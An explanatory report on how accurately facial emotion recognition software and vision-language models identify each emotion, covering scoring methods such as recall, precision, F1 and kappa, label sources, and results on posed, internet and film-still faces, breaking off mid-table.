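# How accurately facial emotion recognition detects each emotion, and when it leans towards negative labels

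## What does a facial emotion recognition system output, and how is it scored?

Facial emotion recognition is software that assigns emotion labels or scores to a face in an image or video. Companies and researchers use it in areas such as market research, tutoring programs and robots. Its accuracy differs greatly between emotions, and the published findings about those differences seem to conflict. On test images with known labels, the software usually recognises happiness most accurately. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three neural networks on photographs from the internet and found that the networks had more trouble with fear, sadness and disgust than with happiness. Some live studies found that the software detected negative emotions best. Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025), in *MathBuddy*, tested a mathematics tutor that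 analyses the student's face and typed messages, and it detected 98% of the negative states but missed most of the neutral and positive ones. Whether such results contradict each other depends on what the software outputs and what the researchers counted as a correct answer.

### From a webcam frame to a label

Given a webcam frame of a student working on a mathematics problem, the software first locates the face. It then finds landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses them to crop, rotate and scale the picture so that every face has the same size and position. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit that can place either 68 landmarks or a mesh of 468 points on a face. The developer has to decide what the software does when it finds no face. The face component in Kar and colleagues' tutor returns "neutral" in that case,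 so a student who turns away from the camera may add to the neutral count.

The next step turns the cropped picture into features, which are numbers that describe the face. Older programs compute measures of texture and shape that engineers designed by hand. Deep neural networks instead learn from labelled images which patterns of pixels to use, and people usually cannot interpret those patterns. FaceReader 7, a commercial program, combines two methods. *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* (Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss, 2019) describes how one part of the program works from 500 key points on the face while a deep network analyses the same face, and how the program merges the two results into one classification.

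Many systems also measure action units. These are the numbered facial movements of the Facial Action Coding System, a manual that the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues developed for human coders. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The manual lists 44 action units, each graded from 0 (absent) to 5 (maximum). It separates describing a movement from interpreting it, so a coder records units 6 and 12 before concluding that the combination fits happiness. Coding one minute of video by hand can take two hours, which explains much of the interest in automation. In several of the toolkits that Wu and colleagues compare, one model detects action units and a separate model assigns emotions, so the software can label a face "angry" without using the action units associated with anger.

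The emotion model produces one raw number, z, for each emotion class, that is, for each label it is able to give. A function called softmax commonly converts these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j

Suppose the student is frowning at an equation, and the network's scores are 0.38 for anger, 0.34 for neutral, 0.14 for sadness, 0.06 for disgust, 0.04 for happiness, 0.03 for fear and 0.01 for surprise. The usual rule picks the class with the highest score, so the frame is labelled "angry", and the label doesn't show that neutral was only 0.04 behind. The 0.38 reflects how highly the network scores anger relative to the other classes on its list, not how angry the student looks. The scores have to add up to 1 even when no class on the list fits the face well.

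A camera delivers many frames a second, while a tutor or a robot usually needs one state per message or per conversation. Kar and colleagues group consecutive frames with the same label, multiply the duration of each group by a weight that halves every 120 seconds, and choose the emotion with the largest total:

total for an emotion = sum of (duration × 0.5^(age in seconds / 120))

Under this rule, ten seconds of neutral that ended four minutes ago count as 2.5, and three seconds of anger that ended just now count as 3. The label is then "angry", although the student looked neutral for more than three times as long. The tutor also reduces its seven facial labels to positive, neutral and negative, and combines the result with an estimate from the student's text. Students therefore judged a label based on many frames and their text, rather than the output for any single frame.

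Other researchers keep more detail. *Beyond Questionnaires* (2025), a study of social anxiety, used the toolkit OpenFace 2.0 to analyse videos of 92 participants and summarised each action unit by its mean, median, range, maximum and several other statistics. The choice of statistic matters because a one-second frown barely changes an action unit's mean over a five-minute video but can determine its maximum.

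### Emotion classes, valence and posed expressions

Most systems use the six emotions for which Ekman proposed distinctive and universal facial expressions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Developers add neutral, which makes seven classes. Some add contempt as an eighth, though Skiendziel and colleagues note that psychologists still dispute whether it is a basic emotion. Wu and colleagues use eleven classes for short videos, including anxiety, helplessness and disappointment. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) presents a commercial toolkit that adds sentimentality and confusion to the basic emotions and measures attention separately. The standard seven classes don't include calm or concentration, so a system with only those seven must give a calm or concentrating face some other label.

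A system can instead place the face on a continuous scale. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017), a large database of facial images, uses two such scales, valence (how positive or negative a state is) and arousal (how excited or calm it is). Both typically run from −1 to 1. Many studies simplify valence to three classes, positive, neutral and negative, and form the negative class by pooling anger, fear, sadness and disgust into one label.

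The faces also differ in whether their expressions are posed or spontaneous. A person makes a posed expression on request, while a spontaneous one arises by itself, for example while someone watches a film or talks to a friend. Mollahosseini and colleagues point to evidence that the two can differ in configuration, intensity and timing. Photographs from the internet are hard to classify as either, because nobody recorded whether the person was posing.

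### How a general vision-language model differs

A vision-language model, such as a recent GPT or Gemini model, takes images and text as input and replies in text. It has no built-in list of emotion scores, so the researcher has to ask it a question and convert the reply into a form that can be scored. Both steps affect the result.

One solution is to give the model all the candidate labels along with the face, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did with 20 models in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Several models did not answer in the requested format, so the researchers needed more elaborate text matching to extract their answers. *Reading Smiles* (2025) asked GPT-4o for an emotion, valence and arousal, and visible details such as eyebrow position and whether the teeth were showing.

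In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) showed videos of people doing craft work with a robot to two Gemini models, which answered in sentences. For comparison, they also used DeepFace, a conventional emotion classifier, paired with an object detector. For one video, the conventional pair produced "neutral person, scissors, chair", while Gemini 2.5 Flash described a person concentrating on the task with a serious demeanour. A sentence can describe states for which the classifier has no label. Because a sentence can't simply be marked right or wrong, Hong and colleagues measured how similar its meaning was to descriptions by human observers.

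The score can depend on how researchers extract the answer, even with the same model and picture. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models on computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated. They measured agreement with individual experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the models wrote out a list of emotions with ratings, they averaged 0.425 on the five categories where experts agreed most. When the researchers instead asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability of "yes", the same models averaged 0.553. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.468, so the models scored below a human expert with the first method and above one with the second. About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the rest from using the probability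 instead of the written answer.

Models that classify emotion in video may see only some of the frames. Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, gave their models at most sixteen evenly spaced frames per clip, or roughly one every two-thirds of a second in a ten-second clip. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, argue that such sparse sampling works poorly for emotion because some expressions last only a quarter to half a second and can fall between two frames.

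### Four sources of reference labels

Researchers score these systems by comparing their output with reference labels, the labels they treat as correct. These labels have four common sources, and what a score measures depends on the source.

When people pose expressions on request, the emotion they were asked to show can serve as the label. Skiendziel and colleagues tested FaceReader 7 on recordings of 80 people who had imitated model pictures of each emotion. The volunteers practised in front of a mirror, received feedback, and repeated each expression until it matched the model well enough. A score against these labels measures how well the software recognises the expression a person was trying to make. It doesn't measure how well the software detects feelings, because a volunteer can make an angry face without being angry.

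When photographs and film clips come without an instruction to show a particular emotion, researchers ask outside raters what they see. Twelve annotators labelled about 450,000 images for AffectNet, and 36,000 of them were labelled by two annotators. In DFEW, a set of video clips, each clip gets ten votes, and an emotion needs at least six to become the reference label. All ten annotators agreed on 3,114 of the 11,697 test clips that Pandey and colleagues used. If six annotators choose neutral and four choose sadness, ordinary scoring treats "sad" as an error as serious as "angry", which nobody chose. Agreement with raters measures whether the software labels a face as observers would, and Pandey and colleagues stress that the person's underlying emotion remains unknown.

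Self-report is a person's own statement of what they felt, given without seeing the system's label. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, had 20 people talk with a humanoid robot for about five minutes at a time. After each conversation, participants said which emotion they had felt, using a chart of valence and arousal. Scoring the system against these answers measures whether its face label matches the feeling the person reports. The label and the answer may cover different stretches of time, because a face changes from second to second and the participant gives one answer for the whole conversation.

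Finally, researchers can show people the system's labels and let them keep or change each one. This report calls the result corrected labels. In Kar and colleagues' study, the 30 participants reviewed their own tutoring conversations this way. The score measures whether users accept a label after seeing it. This is a weaker test than self-report, because a user who doesn't remember the moment clearly may leave the label unchanged, which then counts as correct.

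A system's measured accuracy can depend on who supplies the emotion labels it is scored against. Telkom University's *visual language models train robots to read human emotions* (2026), a news account of work by Hong and colleagues, reports that a vision-language model classified people's emotions much as outside observers did, but was significantly less accurate when scored against what the people themselves reported.

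### Scoring with a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix compares the reference labels with the system's labels. The invented example below covers 100 webcam frames and three classes. Its rows show the reference labels, and its columns show the system's labels.

| Reference label | System: negative | System: neutral | System: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Neutral | 24 | 24 | 2 | 50 |
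| Positive | 6 | 3 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 48 | 28 | 24 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all frames:

accuracy = (18 + 24 + 21) / 100 = 0.63

Three further scores apply to one class at a time. Recall is the share of a class's frames that the system labels as that class. Precision is the share of the system's labels for a class that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

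recall = correct labels of the class / row total

precision = correct labels of the class / column total

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18/20 = 0.90 | 18/48 = 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Neutral | 24/50 = 0.48 | 24/28 = 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 21/30 = 0.70 | 21/24 = 0.88 | 0.78 |

This system detects the negative class best by recall, finding 18 of 20 frames, but by precision and F1 the negative class comes last and the positive class first. A claim that a system "detects negative emotion better" is therefore incomplete unless it names the score. The system labelled 48 frames as negative, while the reference labels contain only 20. Such over-detection raises recall almost automatically. A program that called every frame negative would reach a recall of 1.00 for that class, with a precision of 0.20. False alarms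 might be acceptable for a tutor that must not overlook a single frustrated student, but a tutor that changes its behaviour at every negative label would do so wrongly five times out of eight.

Overall scores can hide the same problem. A program that called every frame neutral would have an accuracy of 0.50 in this example, because half the frames are neutral. The average recall over classes gives each class the same weight however common it is:

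average recall = (0.90 + 0.48 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.69

The program that always answers "neutral" has an average recall of only 0.33. Researchers who work with video call this score "unweighted average recall". They call accuracy "weighted average recall", because weighting each class's recall by its share of the frames gives the accuracy (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.48 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.63). Averaging F1 over the classes also gives every class equal weight. One of the networks that Jamróz and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.73 on a set of internet photographs but an average F1 of 0.50, which suggested poor results on the less common emotions.

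Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, which is the same as accuracy, with the expected agreement, p_e, which would result if the system gave out its labels in the same proportions but without regard to the face:

p_e = 0.20 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.28 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.308

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.63 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308) = 0.47

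A program that gives every frame the same label has a kappa of 0. Weighted kappa, a version for ratings on an ordered scale, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Hallmen and colleagues used this measure for their experts and models.

Several of these scores also depend on the base rate, which is how common each class is among the faces. Suppose the same system is tested on 100 frames of each class and makes errors at the same rates. It labels 90 negative, 48 neutral and 20 positive frames as negative. Recall for the negative class is still 0.90, but precision rises from 0.38 to 90/158, or 0.57. Accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.69 and kappa from 0.47 to 0.54. Balanced test sets are common in research. Agarwal and colleagues drew 100 DFEW videos per class so that frequent emotions could not hide poor results on rare ones. Balancing makes the classes easier to compare, but precision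 on a balanced set is a poor guide to precision in a classroom where most faces are neutral most of the time.

Valence on a continuous scale needs a different measure, and Wu and colleagues use the concordance correlation coefficient. With r for the ordinary correlation, s for the standard deviations and m for the means of the system's values (x) and the reference values (y), it is:

concordance = 2 × r × s_x × s_y / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

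The last term matters for any system that leans towards negative estimates. If its valence estimates were 0.3 too low for every face, the ordinary correlation would still be 1. But if the estimates and the labels both had a standard deviation of 0.3, concordance would fall to 0.67.

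## Which emotions are recognised best on standard sets of labelled faces?

Software recognises happiness best in almost every test on standard sets of labelled faces. Of the six basic emotions, it usually recognises fear worst, and it does even worse on contempt where a set includes it. The ranking of the rest depends on the kind of picture. Software recognises disgust well in posed photographs but poorly in those from the internet, and its results for neutral faces range from nearly perfect to poor.

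### Posed expressions and commercial software

FaceReader 7's accuracy varied widely between emotions. Skiendziel and colleagues tested it on 480 clips, one of each of six emotions from each of 80 volunteers. The program labelled 79% of the clips correctly, or 80% when the researchers first calibrated it on each person's neutral face. Without calibration, recall was 100% for happiness, 88% for surprise, 84% for anger, 76% for disgust, 75% for sadness and 51% for fear. Every clip began and ended with a neutral face, so the researchers ignored the neutral score and took the highest of the other six. Their figures therefore don't measure how often FaceReader would have called an emotional face neutral, which is a common error in other programs.

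The emotions rank differently by precision, calculated from the same confusion matrix. FaceReader labelled 106 clips as happy, but only 80 of them were, a precision of 75%. Of the other 26 clips, 14 showed disgust. FaceReader labelled 49 clips as fear and was right about 41 of them, a precision of 84%.

A third of the fear clips were classified as surprise. In the Facial Action Coding System, both expressions include raised brows, raised upper eyelids and an open mouth, but fear also involves lowering the brows and stretching the lips. Human coders rated lip stretching in the fear clips at an average of only 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 5, so this distinguishing movement was often missing. People also find the two expressions hard to tell apart. Skiendziel and colleagues cite studies in which human recall for fear ranged from 39% to 90%. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*,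 which tested a classifier built on Apple's ARKit face tracking, found that both the classifier and human raters did well on joy and surprise but worse on contempt and on telling fear from surprise.

The confusion of disgust with happiness is more surprising. In the disgust clips, FaceReader gave raised lip corners an average score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human coders saw almost no such movement. The program may have mistaken the raised upper lip of a disgusted face for part of a smile.

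Fear did not have the lowest accuracy in every version of FaceReader. Skiendziel and colleagues cite a test of version 4 in which accuracy was 96% for happiness, 94% for surprise, and 85% for both fear and disgust. In a test of version 6, accuracy was 96% for happiness, 94% for surprise and neutral faces, 92% for disgust, 86% for sadness, 82% for fear and 76% for anger. The tests used different pictures, so the fall in accuracy for fear from 85% to 51% doesn't mean that the program got worse.

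A comparison on the same photographs is more informative. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested five commercial systems in *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*. They used 838 posed photographs from three databases, about 120 for each of seven classes. Baidu's system labelled 96% correctly, Amazon's 87%, Microsoft's 85%, Face++ 82% and Affectiva's 67%. On average, the systems correctly labelled 99% of happy faces, 98% of neutral, 97% of surprised, 91% of disgusted, 85% of sad, 64% of angry and 56% of fearful faces. The neutral figure covers only four systems because Affectiva's had no neutral class.

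Recall varied little between systems for happiness, from 94% to 100%, but ranged from 48% to 97% for anger and from 8% to 90% for fear. Baidu's system achieved the 90%, so posed fear is evidently recognisable. The low average for fear comes from systems that tend to label it as surprise.

Two of the systems, Microsoft's and Face++, leaned towards neutral. Microsoft's labelled only 48% of angry faces as angry, though 92% of its "angry" labels were right. It labelled every neutral face correctly, but 36% of its neutral labels were for faces that showed an emotion. Face++ showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues conclude that both under-predict anger and over-predict neutral, which is the opposite of a lean towards negative labels. Affectiva's system, which could not label a face neutral, tended to label angry faces sad.

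Yang and colleagues also altered the photographs to imitate poor phone pictures. Heavy blur cut the accuracy of Baidu's system from 96% to 52%, but Amazon's only from 87% to 83%. When they rotated the pictures by 45 degrees, Microsoft's system found a face in about 5% of them, and Affectiva's found none. A system that does better than another on clean, frontal photographs can therefore do worse on everyday ones.

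An earlier validation compared AFFDEX, Affectiva's program, with its rival FACET on 600 pictures from the same three databases. AFFDEX labelled 73% correctly and FACET 97%. AFFDEX mislabelled fear as surprise and anger as sadness, as Yang and colleagues also found later. When 110 students imitated pictures of emotional expressions in front of a webcam, accuracy fell to 55% for AFFDEX and 63% for FACET. Both programs still recognised most of the happy faces (91% and 98%) but few of the fearful ones (1% and 10%). Nobody checked how well the students had imitated the pictures, so the figures for fear reflect both the programs' errors and the difficulty of making a fearful face on request.

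### When software beats people on neutral faces

The high recall for neutral faces in Yang and colleagues' comparison (the Melbourne test) fits an older result. *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral* (Lewinski, 2015) compared FaceReader with human judges on 100 photographs of neutral faces. The software was 90% accurate and the judges were 59% accurate.

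Seventy of the photographs came from the Karolinska set and 30 from the Warsaw set. The actors in both sets had been trained and told to keep a neutral face. A certified coder checked every picture and found no facial movement that would indicate emotion. For the figure for human judges, Lewinski used ratings that the makers of the two databases had already collected. Those judges had chosen one label per face from the six basic emotions, neutral, and a few other options.

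The two percentages measure slightly different things. The human figure is the share of judges who chose "neutral", averaged over the photographs. The software figure is FaceReader's average neutral score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A face with a neutral score of 0.7 would normally be labelled "neutral" but adds only 0.7 to the average, so the share of faces that FaceReader would have labelled neutral may be higher than 90%. The judges' further options included "indistinct" in one database and "acceptance" and "anticipation" in the other. A judge who chose "indistinct" was counted as wrong without having seen any emotion in the face, so the 41% of answers that missed "neutral" were not all false reports of emotion.

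FaceReader could also have benefited from being trained on some of the test pictures. Its more than 10,000 training images included the Karolinska set but not the Warsaw set. Lewinski therefore analysed the two sets separately, and the software did clearly better on both. Memorised pictures can't be the whole explanation, although the Warsaw photographs closely follow the Karolinska method and so would still have resembled pictures used in training.

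Lewinski suggests two possible reasons for the low human score but tested neither. People may expect a slight smile, so a face without one looks unfriendly. They may also search for meaning that isn't there, because in daily life they always see faces in some context. The result shows that software can recognise neutral faces well, at least when actors deliberately keep their faces still for a camera. The resting face of somebody who is busy with something else is harder to recognise.

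### Photographs from the internet

Most researchers now train and test on large collections of photographs from the internet. The best known are AffectNet, RAF-DB and FER2013. FERPlus uses the FER2013 photographs with newer labels. Outside raters labelled the photographs and sometimes disagreed, so some of the reference labels are wrong.

These collections contain many more faces for some emotions than for others. Zhang and colleagues pooled 359,189 labelled faces from public sources to train a model. Happy (147,370) and neutral (87,920) faces make up about two thirds of the pool. The rest are sad (35,601), angry (33,765), surprised (15,474), fearful (14,737), disgusted (12,572) and contemptuous (11,750). Jamróz and colleagues found that happy faces were the most common and neutral faces the second most common in all three sets they used, and suspect that people upload such pictures most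 often.

These proportions affect both training and scoring. A network trained on few examples of disgust has less to learn from, and getting those few wrong adds little to its total training error. On a test set with the same proportions, labelling every face "happy" would give an accuracy of 41%. The AffectNet test images are usually balanced, with 500 per class.

Jamróz and colleagues trained three networks, POSTER++, DAN and DMUE, on the AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW datasets. When trained on RAF-DB and tested on AffectNet, POSTER++ most often confused surprise with fear, and sadness with neutral and disgust. The researchers attribute the networks' greater difficulty with fear, sadness and disgust than with happiness to overfitting on the common happy class and to expressions so similar that human raters confuse them too.

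The posed photographs help to separate the two reasons. Fear and surprise remain hard to tell apart in the Melbourne test, even though every class had the same number of pictures, so resemblance must matter for that pair. The five commercial systems recognised 91% of posed disgust, which suggests that the expression is distinctive when an actor makes it fully. The poor results for disgust on internet photographs are probably due more to the small number of examples, weaker expressions and uncertain labels than to resemblance. The comparison is only suggestive, because the companies do not disclose what they trained on.

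### What happens when a network meets a new set

A network trained on one collection can learn the quirks of that collection, such as how its raters use the word "disgust", as well as the expressions themselves. To measure this, Jamróz and colleagues tested each network on all three collections. The table below shows the results for POSTER++, the most accurate of the three networks. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1 averaged over the classes.

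| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.54 / 0.39 |
| RAF-DB | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.52 / 0.39 |
| ExpW | 0.42 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.50 |

On each test set, the best result belongs to the network trained on the same collection. The network trained on RAF-DB reaches an accuracy of 0.92 there but labels barely half of the AffectNet images correctly. The network trained on AffectNet has a higher accuracy on RAF-DB (0.75) than on AffectNet (0.67), so the table doesn't fully support Jamróz and colleagues' statement that any change of test set lowers the results. That network's F1 does fall, from 0.67 to 0.63, as one would expect if RAF-DB's many happy faces raised the accuracy while the rarer classes were recognised less well.

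The other networks show the same pattern, and some drops are larger. DAN fell from 0.76 on RAF-DB to 0.37 on ExpW. *An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy for Zero-shot Facial Expression* (2025) reports a still weaker result for ResEmoteNet, which at the time held the best published scores on AffectNet, FERPlus and RAF-DB. After training on RAF-DB, it labelled 27% of the AffectNet images and 35% of the FERPlus images correctly. Its average recall on FERPlus was 0.21, compared with 0.14 for guessing among seven classes.

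Switching to a different collection lowers accuracy more for some emotions than for others. After training on ExpW, which contains many neutral faces, POSTER++ labelled far too many AffectNet faces neutral. Its results were by far the worst for anger, disgust and fear, the three rarest classes in ExpW, so in this case the switch made the network miss negative emotions.

Systems that score well on familiar photographs can also do much worse on acted video. In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested FaceReader 10, several trained networks and several vision-language models. FaceReader's maker reports 98.7% accuracy on one database of posed photographs and 97.2% on another, and the researchers confirmed this performance. They then used two video collections in which actors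 speak set sentences with different emotions, partly because FaceReader's training data did not include them. On one of them, CREMA-D, FaceReader did worse than random guessing. Average recall across all the systems fell from about 72% on the photographs to below 30% in the harder conditions. Unfamiliar data is not the only possible cause, because the speaking actors also showed weaker expressions than the people in the photographs. All the systems leaned towards happiness and often mislabelled negative emotions.

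### General vision-language models

The most detailed results for general models come from Zhang and colleagues, who gave 20 vision-language models 11,072 test images from RAF-DB, FERPlus, AffectNet and SFEW 2.0 (a set of film stills). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 62%. The paper calls its figures for each emotion accuracy, but they look like F1 scores. GPT-4o called nearly every face neutral, which would give a recall close to 100% for neutral, but the paper lists 37. Always answering "neutral" on these images would give an F1 of almost exactly 37%.

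The 18 models other than GPT-4o and GPT-5 had an average F1 of 78% for happiness, 55% for neutral, 54% for surprise, 52% for sadness, 47% for anger, 27% for disgust, 17% for fear and 5% for contempt. All 18 scored highest on happiness. The best scores on the hardest classes were also low, at 43% for fear and 42% for disgust, both from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20% for contempt, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also scored poorly on classes with higher averages. One version of LLaVA-Next scored 84% on happiness but only 6% on neutral, while another scored 62% on neutral and 6% on sadness.

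The table shows these averages beside the results on posed faces, all as percentages. The F1 column is not directly comparable with the recall columns because F1 also depends on precision.

| | Skiendziel and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lewinski | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 480 posed clips | 838 posed photographs | 100 posed neutral photographs | 11,072 internet photographs and film stills |
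| Source of labels | Instruction to the volunteer | Instruction to the actor, checked by judges | Instruction to the actor, checked by a coder | Mainly outside raters |
| System | FaceReader 7 | Average of five commercial systems | FaceReader | Average of 18 vision-language models |
| Year | 2019 | Undated | 2015 | 2025 |
| Score | Recall | Recall | Average neutral score | F1 |
| Happiness | 100 | 99 | – | 78 |
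| Neutral | – | 98 | 90 | 55 |
| Surprise | 88 | 97 | – | 54 |
| Sadness | 75 | 85 | – | 52 |
| Anger | 84 | 64 | – | 47 |
| Disgust | 76 | 91 | – | 27 |
| Fear | 51 | 56 | – | 17 |
| Contempt | – | – | – | 5 |

Contempt looks just as hard to recognise when the test set is balanced. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled 53.03% of the AffectNet images correctly with seven classes and 46.39% when contempt was added as an eighth. If the model had recognised no contemptuous faces and done as well as before on the rest, its accuracy would have been seven eighths of 53.03%, or 46.40%. Other combinations of errors could produce the same total, but the match suggests that the model hardly ever recognised contempt.

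The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 need caution because other tests of OpenAI's models found nothing similar. Both had an overall accuracy of about 23%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the models falling back on "neutral" when a picture is blurry. GPT-4V, an older model, labelled 76% of the RAF-DB images correctly according to *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions*, compared with 23% for GPT-4o in Zhang and colleagues' test on the same collection. In *Reading Smiles*, GPT-4o-mini had the highest average recall of ten vision-language models on 3,500 balanced AffectNet images, at 0.53.

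A technical fault could explain the difference. The industry-analysis site AIMultiple encountered one when it tested vision-language models on 70 photographs. In an early run, every model it reached through an intermediary service scored between 7% and 21%, while those it reached directly scored between 51% and 63%. When AIMultiple deliberately removed the pictures, seven of twelve models gave the same label to all 70 questions. Zhang and colleagues used the companies' own interfaces, so they did not have exactly this problem. But a model that answers "neutral" to almost everything behaves much like one that never received a usable picture, so its score is weak evidence of how well it recognises emotions.

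The general models do much better on posed photographs, and the emotions rank in their usual order. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test on the NimStim set, in which GPT-4o labelled 86% of faces correctly, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. Happy, calm or neutral, and surprised faces were the easiest. The models mislabelled fear as surprise in 36% to 52% of cases, at least as often as FaceReader 7 did.

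Newer models still recognise some emotions better than others. In its final test, AIMultiple showed the 70 photographs five times to each of twelve models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest with 67%, but the differences between the models were too small to be statistically reliable. The twelve models together recognised anger only 22% of the time. With seven classes, there were only about ten photographs per emotion, so a few unusual or badly labelled pictures of anger could account for much of this result.

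Training on labelled faces still helps. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on their pooled images, and its accuracy over the four test sets rose from 54% to 69%. On RAF-DB, the best general model in their test reached 79%, while POSTER++, which had been trained on that collection, reached 92%. The advantage disappears on unfamiliar pictures. After training on RAF-DB, POSTER++ labelled 49% of the AffectNet images correctly, slightly less than GPT-4o-mini did in *Reading Smiles*.

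In these tests, any reported lean by a general model is towards happiness or neutral. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues found the lean towards happiness especially strong in vision-language models, some of which had an F1 near zero for fear or anger. In *Reading Smiles*, GPT-4o-mini answered "happiness" for most of the faces on which it wrongly reported visible teeth. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) examined such a lean in Qwen2.5 by changing the list of permitted answers. The model's answers clustered on neutral when every emotion was available, and "happy" became the most common answer when the researchers removed neutral from the list.

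## What changes when the faces are not posed by trained actors?

The highest accuracies so far came from people who had practised their expressions for the camera. Accuracy falls when untrained people pose, when the faces come from film scenes, and when expressions are spontaneous. Happiness usually remains the easiest emotion to recognise, while the software often misses most cases of fear, disgust and sadness. It tends to label those missed faces neutral or happy, so these errors lean away from negative labels.

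### Untrained people posing

Höfling, Alpers and colleagues (2022), in *What's in a face*, used FaceReader 7.1 to compare photographs of 70 trained actresses with videos of 70 female students. The students imitated pictures of expressions, each labelled with the emotion, for five seconds each. The researchers averaged the score that the program gave to the intended emotion, here on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than counting correct labels.

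| Intended emotion | Trained actresses | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 95 | 79 |
| Anger | 76 | 56 |
| Surprise | 88 | 51 |
| Sadness | 83 | 45 |
| Disgust | 87 | 41 |
| Fear | 74 | 23 |

The score for happiness fell by less than a fifth and the score for fear by more than two thirds. Part of the drop may come from the method. The researchers took each student's score in the second before the imitation as a baseline and subtracted it, which they could not do for the photographs. One of the three photograph collections was also the Karolinska set, which FaceReader's makers had used to train it.

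The students moved their faces less than the actresses for every emotion, and sometimes differently. For sadness, they pulled down the corners of the mouth (an average of 38, against 65 for the actresses) but hardly raised the inner brows (11 against 59). For fear, they barely raised the upper eyelids (15 against 63).

These weak movements were still enough to distinguish each emotion from a neutral face. Höfling and colleagues trained small neural networks to do this using only the action units that FaceReader had measured. For the students, the networks were 97% accurate for fear, even though FaceReader's average fear score for their fearful faces was only 23, and at least 92% accurate for every other emotion. The networks had an easier task than FaceReader, because they chose between two answers rather than seven and had learned from other students in the same experiment.

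### Actors in film scenes

Film actors are trained, but they play a scene instead of demonstrating a textbook expression. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) tested three commercial systems on 1,246 posed photographs and 1,387 film stills. The makers of the film collection searched subtitles for words that suggest emotion, and trained coders then labelled the scenes. Volunteers rated the expressions in the stills as more genuine than the posed ones, with an average of 5.6 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale.

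The table gives recall in per cent, first for the posed photographs and then for the film stills. It covers only pictures in which the system found a usable face.

| | Microsoft Azure | Face++ | FaceReader 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100 → 85 | 99 → 48 | 100 → 42 |
| Neutral | 100 → 94 | 94 → 40 | 99 → 68 |
| Surprise | 98 → 56 | 97 → 66 | 98 → 34 |
| Sadness | 88 → 48 | 81 → 19 | 98 → 16 |
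| Anger | 51 → 38 | 49 → 15 | 96 → 14 |
| Disgust | 85 → 10 | 89 → 16 | 97 → 15 |
| Fear | 46 → 3 | 40 → 18 | 88 → 0 |
| All classes (accuracy) | 81 → 57 | 79 → 32 | 97 → 31 |

FaceReader had the highest accuracy on the posed photographs and the lowest on the stills. It also produced no usable result for 74% of the stills, partly because the researchers followed the maker's advice and discarded faces the program had detected poorly. Azure failed to detect a face in 20% of the stills, and Face++ failed in less than 1%.

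Azure more often missed negative emotions than wrongly reported them. It detected 38% of the angry faces, but 87% of its "angry" labels were right. It detected 48% of the sad faces, and 77% of its "sad" labels were right.

We can also use recall and precision to calculate how often a system used each label. Azure found a face in 196 neutral stills and correctly labelled 94% of them, or about 184. Only 38% of its neutral labels were right, so it must have used that label about 184 / 0.38 = 485 times. That is 44% of the 1,105 stills in which it found a face, although only 18% of those were neutral. The next table repeats the calculation for all three systems, pooling the four negative emotions.

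| | Neutral stills | Neutral labels | Negative stills | Negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 18% | 44% | 49% | 20% |
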